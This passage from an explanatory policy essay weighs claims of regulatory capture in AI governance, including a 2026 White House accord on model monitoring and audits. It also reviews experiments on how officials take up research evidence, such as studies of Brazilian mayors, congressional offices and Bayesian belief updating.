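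The charge of regulatory capture fits Altman's 2023 proposal for compulsory licences better than it fits SB 53, because a licence can keep a competitor out of the market completely. But Congress never passed a licensing law, so there is no policy change for capture to explain. The accusers also have interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture, including Andreessen's firm, which invests in AI start-ups. Sacks's own firm also invests in them. Their arguments could still be right, but they need the same proof as anyone else's.

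### Have philanthropic funders gained too much influence?

In October 2023 *Politico* reported on Open Philanthropy's support for the Horizon fellowship and its network of specialists in Washington. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna; it has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. Critics said the network drew attention to extinction and biological weapons and away from present harms such as biased software. They also suspected that the network would help companies close to the foundation, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic.

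Two months later *Politico* reported that RAND, a large American think tank, had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year and had helped draft President Biden's order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.

Horizon replied that the foundation had no say in selecting or placing fellows, and RAND defended the independence of its research. Defenders of fellowships can also point out that Congress itself pays for few technical staff, and that companies fund such posts too. *Politico* reported in the same period that Google and Microsoft were among the companies doing so for AI fellows. One expert told Wei and colleagues that technical staff sometimes make an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. Fellows might therefore move policy towards more or less regulation, depending partly on who selects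 them.

Deliberate action is easier to show in this case than in the others, because the foundation published its grants and openly aimed to reduce catastrophic risks. The shift in policy is harder to find, since Congress passed no law on catastrophic AI risk and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. An accuser would also have to show that the funders' priorities go against the public interest. In a September 2026 poll cited in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. This suggests concern about AI is widespread, but it does not show whether people worry more about biased software or extinction.

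Wei and colleagues are themselves connected to this dispute, because the lead researcher was a fellow at RAND and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study. The study covered only corporate influence, so it could not show whether the experts were equally worried about foundations.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

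The companies also agreed to meet and set standards together. According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single way to test models. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

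Trump's AI industry pledge raises suspicion of capture because Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, drafted it. Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Semafor, 2026) reports that he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. He sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which relays Semafor's account. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about shared principles and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

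Under the standard of proof, an accuser would first need to say clearly what the public interest is. The accuser might argue that it requires people with legal powers to inspect the most capable models, because companies that police themselves will overlook problems that are expensive to fix. A defender could answer that compulsory inspections would slow American companies and help China. The accord's own auditors could supply evidence on whether companies overlook such problems, if they publish what they find and whether the companies fix it.

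The accord did not repeal or weaken any existing rule, and it formally added a safeguard, since no federal law had required outside audits. It added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to admit embedded evaluators. Showing corrosive capture would require evidence that the government would otherwise have done something stricter. In December AP reported that members of Congress were discussing bills, some of them bipartisan, that would require incident reports and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models. If Congress dropped these bills and its leaders cited the accord as the reason, the case for capture would be much stronger.

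There is more evidence of deliberate action by the companies, but the account of Zuckerberg's role relies on an unnamed source. Drafting a text would not prove that he wanted to weaken public protection, either. He and Amodei both called the accord a start. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of capture, treated the accord as a success and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

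Capture is therefore unproven. Proving it or ruling it out would require the earlier drafts, the messages between the companies and the White House, and any plans officials were considering before the dinner. On its own, the accord would probably be weak capture at most, because voluntary audits are likely to be better than none. If the accord prevented a stronger law, the harm could be much greater.

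### Which safeguards work?

There is no accepted way to measure capture, as an article in ProMarket notes, so researchers cannot count cases before and after a reform. Most of the better evidence comes from outside AI and concerns only whether a safeguard changes what advisers or auditors say.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse if people assume that disclosure solves the problem. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if this incentive was hidden from participants and about $24 if it was disclosed. Participants allowed for the bias, but not by enough. In later experiments, Sunita Sah and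 Loewenstein found that disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict, because many then did so to have nothing to declare.

Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues also doubted that transparency rules would be enough. They were even less hopeful about finding a targeted remedy for cases where officials admire an industry or share its assumptions. For that problem, Wei and colleagues suggest recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds and making them aware of the risk.

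**Recusal.** An adviser with a conflict of interest can withdraw from a decision. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of committees that advised the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs between 2001 and 2004. At least one participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members withdrew. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would have made most results less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed which side had the majority at any meeting.

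Genevieve Pham-Kanter later examined 15 years of these committees' votes. Members with financial ties only to the drug's maker voted for the drug about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. An adviser with a single AI employer, such as the UN Panel's members who work for companies, may therefore be a greater concern than one who consults for many. Recusal is practical when a committee discusses one company's model, but much harder when it discusses general rules for frontier AI, because these affect the adviser's employer at almost every meeting.

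**Balanced membership and open meetings.** The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise federal agencies or the president to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. They must normally announce their meetings, let the public attend and make their records available. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Act applied to the National Security Commission on AI, which had met in private. The commission then held public meetings and released documents. The Act can therefore open an AI advisory body to the public, but this case is not evidence that openness changed the commission's advice.

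The Act also has gaps. Some judges have considered "fairly balanced" too vague to enforce. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office found that some agencies had appointed experts as representatives of an interest group when they should have been independent advisers, which spared the experts a review for conflicts of interest. The Act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, such as Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and it probably did not cover the meeting at which executives signed the accord. Hindustan Times reported that Trump was also considering a ten-member committee on AI safety. The Act would probably apply if he appointed people from outside the federal government to it.

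Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for research and more technical staff in government. In January 2024 the US government began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. The pilot made researchers less dependent on individual companies, although Nvidia and Microsoft supplied part of the resources. Governments that fund research can also favour work that suits them.

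The strongest evidence on outside audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported levels just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

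The White House accord leaves each company to find its own auditor, much as Gujarat's factories once did. A government could instead charge frontier developers a fee, assign evaluators itself and have a second team repeat some of the evaluators' tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat because few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for one of the companies.

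## What makes policy-makers use evidence?

Independent audits and balanced committees can make advice more trustworthy, but a minister can still ignore it. Cash and colleagues, working mainly from comparisons of past cases, attributed this to a lack of credibility, salience or legitimacy. Other researchers have since run experiments in which they gave randomly chosen officials research findings or contact with researchers, and compared them with officials who did not get the same help.

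### Deciding, understanding and justifying

Policy-makers' use of research can be instrumental, conceptual or tactical, according to *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021). In instrumental use, research directly informs a decision. In conceptual use, it changes how people think about a problem or its solutions, which may affect many later decisions. In tactical use, people cite research to persuade others, or to defend or attack an existing proposal.

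Suppose a study finds that outside testers discover dangers in AI models that the developers missed. If an undecided minister requires outside testing because of the study, she is using it instrumentally. If the study leads her to worry about self-assessment in general, and she later questions how hospitals choose AI systems, her use is conceptual. If she had promised outside testing before the study appeared and now quotes it in parliament, her use is tactical. Her speech might cite the study in the same words in all three cases, so counting citations cannot show how she used it.

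One report can also be used in several ways at once. When Scott Wiener added disclosure rules to California's SB 53, he credited the governor's working group, whose report had apparently changed his bill. But he had proposed similar rules the year before, so the report also helped him defend an old idea. Tactical use can be honest, since a politician can support a sound decision with sound research. It becomes a problem when she would have quoted any study that agreed with her.

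### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested instrumental use on 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a convention in 2016. They invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained the letters, described trials in which they had increased tax payments, and handed out a printed summary. The other 937 mayors were not invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters.

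Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality used the letters by 10 percentage points, compared with a rate of 32% in the uninvited group. That is about one extra municipality for every ten mayors who attended. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so 100 invitations would have produced about four extra adopters, assuming that the invitations had no effect on mayors who stayed away.

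This is a large effect for a 45-minute session, but the research findings may not explain all of it. Some mayors may have just learned that reminder letters existed, or started to think more about unpaid taxes. Hjort and colleagues found no increase in another common tax policy, which counts against the idea that mayors were just paying more attention to taxes. They acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. According to a later paper by the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, the session also gave mayors template letters, which made the policy easy to adopt.

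Hjort and colleagues ran a separate experiment on beliefs with 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then learn the result of a real study by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they gave up more for larger studies. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, though about a quarter did not change them.

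### Matching researchers with Congress

A mayor can order reminder letters alone, but a member of Congress needs a majority to pass a law, so Crowley and colleagues measured what legislators wrote into their bills. Their trial covered 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. Staff of a matching service, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, asked some of the offices what they needed to know about child and family policy, then introduced each office to researchers on those subjects. The staff had trained these researchers to work with legislators. The control offices received publicly available research materials but no matching.

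In the six months after the service began, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained language about research evidence. About 23% more of the matched offices than of the control offices introduced such a bill, but Crowley and colleagues do not make clear whether this is a difference in percentage points or a relative one. Overall, 65% of offices introduced such a bill, so if the two groups were equal in size, the shares were roughly 77% and 54% if the difference is in percentage points, or 72% and 58% if it is relative.

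Staff in the matched offices also rated research as 7% more valuable for understanding problems than staff in the control offices did. Crowley and colleagues found no clear difference in how much the two groups valued it for making specific decisions or winning arguments. This fits the idea that talking with researchers changes how people think about an issue more than how they vote on it.

The control offices also had research materials, so personal contact seems to add something that documents alone do not. But a bill counted as using evidence even if it only called for a new study, and a bill that is introduced may not pass. The team also ran the service it was testing. Because the matched offices received the whole service, the trial cannot show whether the initial questions, the choice of researchers or the meetings made the difference.

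### How officials revise their beliefs

Officials who listen to research can still misread it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared people's reactions to new results with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an old belief with new evidence. For a simple estimate, the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

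The weight *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study result. Variance measures uncertainty, so a less certain result should get less weight. Suppose an official expects a school meals programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study finds 4. If her belief and the study result have equal variance, *k* is one half and her new estimate should be 3. If the result's variance is three times that of her belief, *k* is one quarter and she should move only to 2.5.

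Vivalt and Coville recruited 400 people, mainly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policy-makers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the others were aid staff and researchers. Each participant estimated how likely different effects of a programme were, saw hypothetical results, and then estimated again. The results were randomly better or worse than the participant had expected. Some came with a narrow confidence interval (a range showing how precise the estimate is), some with a wide one and some with none.

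Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the interval. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would justify. Participants were also overconfident, with ranges of likely effects 31% narrower than they should have been. For example, if the evidence justified a range of 2 to 6 percentage points, a typical participant's range might be only about 2.6 to 5.4.

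Researchers' biases were not significantly smaller than policy-makers', but the sample included only about 84 policy-makers, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The bias towards good news is less certain than the neglect of uncertainty. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that Brazilian officials responded more to good news, but they too found that officials probably gave sample size less weight than they should have.

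Presenting results differently can help. People responded more appropriately to uncertainty when Vivalt and Coville gave them sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. This may be because officials already understand that larger studies are more reliable. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. An adviser may therefore need to explain why an experiment is better evidence of cause and effect.

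### How politics filters research

The researchers in these experiments chose which studies officials saw, but in ordinary politics legislators and their allies choose for themselves. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined the scientific papers cited in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from think tanks with a clear political leaning. Only 5% to 6% of the papers appeared in documents from both the Democratic and the Republican side.

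That figure is low partly because many papers have only one policy citation and so cannot be cited by both parties. When Furnas and colleagues randomly reassigned citations between the parties, 12% to 13% of papers had citations from both, more than twice the real share. Among papers with at least two citations from congressional committees, 31% were cited by both parties, compared with the 59% expected by chance.

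The gap arises partly because the parties work on different subjects, but some of it remains when they work on the same one. Furnas and colleagues compared two think tank documents on the minimum wage. The left-leaning one cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning one cited almost only research on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers cited appeared in both documents. A reader of either document would learn something true about the minimum wage but miss much of the evidence.

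The parties also differ in how often they cite research and how much they trust scientists. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as documents from Republican-controlled committees. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in or around government, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge.

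Tactical use of evidence would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove it. The two sides may sincerely care about different effects of the same policy. Committee documents also include witnesses' written statements, so a citation may have been chosen by a witness rather than a politician. General promises to use evidence do not settle the question either. Tran and colleagues point out that President Biden told agencies in 2021 to base decisions on the best available science, and that President Trump withdrew the instruction in 2025 but issued his own order on scientific standards.

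AI research may find it especially hard to reach both parties. In a follow-up study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that the overlap between the computer science papers each party cited was only 20% to 25% of what chance would predict, compared with about half in economics. Papers that both parties cited tended to be older and more prominent among scientists, and were less often preprints. Yet preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024, according to research cited by Tran and colleagues. However, the data on party differences end by 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a prominent political subject, and American politicians from both parties have since worked together on AI bills.

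### Does a duty to reply help?

American law makes it somewhat harder for officials to ignore evidence. An agency that proposes a rule must respond to significant comments when it announces the final version, as a Federalist Society paper explains. Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, which suggests that this duty affects agencies' explanations more than their decisions.

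The remaining third is not proof of influence, because an agency may have planned a change before it read the comment. Not every comment in the other two-thirds was useless, since one that persuaded an agency to keep a good draft would not have changed the text. The duty also makes the agency give reasons, which a court can examine. Love's figures do not measure the duty's effect, because they cannot show how agencies would have behaved without it.

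Agencies can sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and invite public comments only afterwards, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). One possible justification is an immediate threat to safety. An emergency rule after a serious AI incident might therefore take effect before outside researchers could point out a mistake in it.

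Governments can also reward officials for looking for evidence. Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019) reports an experiment in Ethiopia in which incentives to gather evidence before making decisions significantly reduced errors in officials' beliefs. More accurate beliefs do not guarantee better decisions, but these incentives go further than a duty to reply, which officials can meet without learning anything.

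### Which findings carry over to AI risk?

The experiments in Brazil, Congress and the development banks did not concern AI, but Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff published one on AI policy in 2023. Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a control group received a general message about the think tank. Both the story and the expert information increased engagement, such as clicks on links, compared with the control message, so stories as well as expertise can attract legislators' attention, even on a technical subject. The experiment did not measure whether legislators changed their views or votes.

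The finding that officials are interested in research and learn from it held for mayors, congressional staff and aid officials, so it probably applies to officials who work on AI too. They probably also neglect uncertainty. Researchers did the same, so the people who advise on AI may too.

The size of the effect in Brazil probably does not carry over to AI policy. Tax letters are cheap, several trials had shown that they work, and no industry loses money when a town sends them. The mayors also heard from no one who disagreed. A minister considering compulsory tests for AI models will hear from developers who oppose the cost and from scientists who disagree about the danger. Even if a researcher convinces her, she may not be able to win over her colleagues.

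Officials also struggle to tell whether a rule prevents rare events. Suppose AI would cause a disaster in 1% of years, and a safety rule halves that risk. The chance of avoiding disaster for ten years is about 90% without the rule and 95% with it, so ten years without a disaster provide almost no evidence about whether the rule works. An official who neglects uncertainty might conclude that the rule had succeeded or that it was never needed. Advisers can give her more informative evidence by measuring events that happen often, for example by counting how many of 200 attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed.

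Other ways of presenting evidence may help when experts disagree. Vivalt and Coville review earlier experiments in which officials discussed evidence together, saw the combined results of several studies, or received statistical training or decision aids. Each approach had some success in helping people revise their beliefs. This gives modest support to assessments that combine many studies, such as the International AI Safety Report, but the experiments concerned programmes whose effects researchers could measure directly.

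### Conditions that may help

The table separates the conditions that researchers have tested from those that are only plausible. They have not tested any of the conditions on a decision about AI risk.

| Condition | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Take findings directly to the person who decides | Tested on decisions | Raised adoption of a cheap, uncontroversial policy in Brazil |
| Start from a question the policy-maker has asked | Tested only as part of a package | The service in Congress began by asking offices what they needed |
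| Keep in contact | Tested only as part of a package | Same service; the number of meetings varied between offices but not at random |
| Give sample sizes as well as confidence intervals | Partly tested, on beliefs | Sample sizes worked better than the equivalent intervals |
| Reward officials for gathering evidence | Tested on beliefs | Reduced errors in Ethiopia |
| Deliver advice before the decision | Plausible | None of the main experiments varied the timing |
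| Offer a step that officials can take at once | Plausible | All the mayors at the session received the same practical help |
| Send someone without a stake in the outcome | Plausible | No comparison of messengers |
| Require a public reply | Plausible | Agencies reply, but often without changing the rule |

Timing and the choice of messenger matter most for AI, because models change quickly and many experts work for the developers. The lack of a test on messengers is a serious gap. Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*, by a co-developer of the matching service, states that legislators generally consider university researchers more reliable than lobbyists and think tanks. On AI, however, a legislator may reasonably think a company engineer knows more than a university researcher.

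Researchers could test whether the timing of a briefing and the choice of speaker affect legislation in US state legislatures, many of which are considering AI bills. They could offer some offices a briefing before a committee starts to draft a bill and others the same briefing after the first draft. Within each group, they could randomly assign a university researcher or a company engineer to present identical evidence, then compare the resulting bills and amendments. An opposing expert could also speak at some briefings, to test whether any effect persists when experts disagree.
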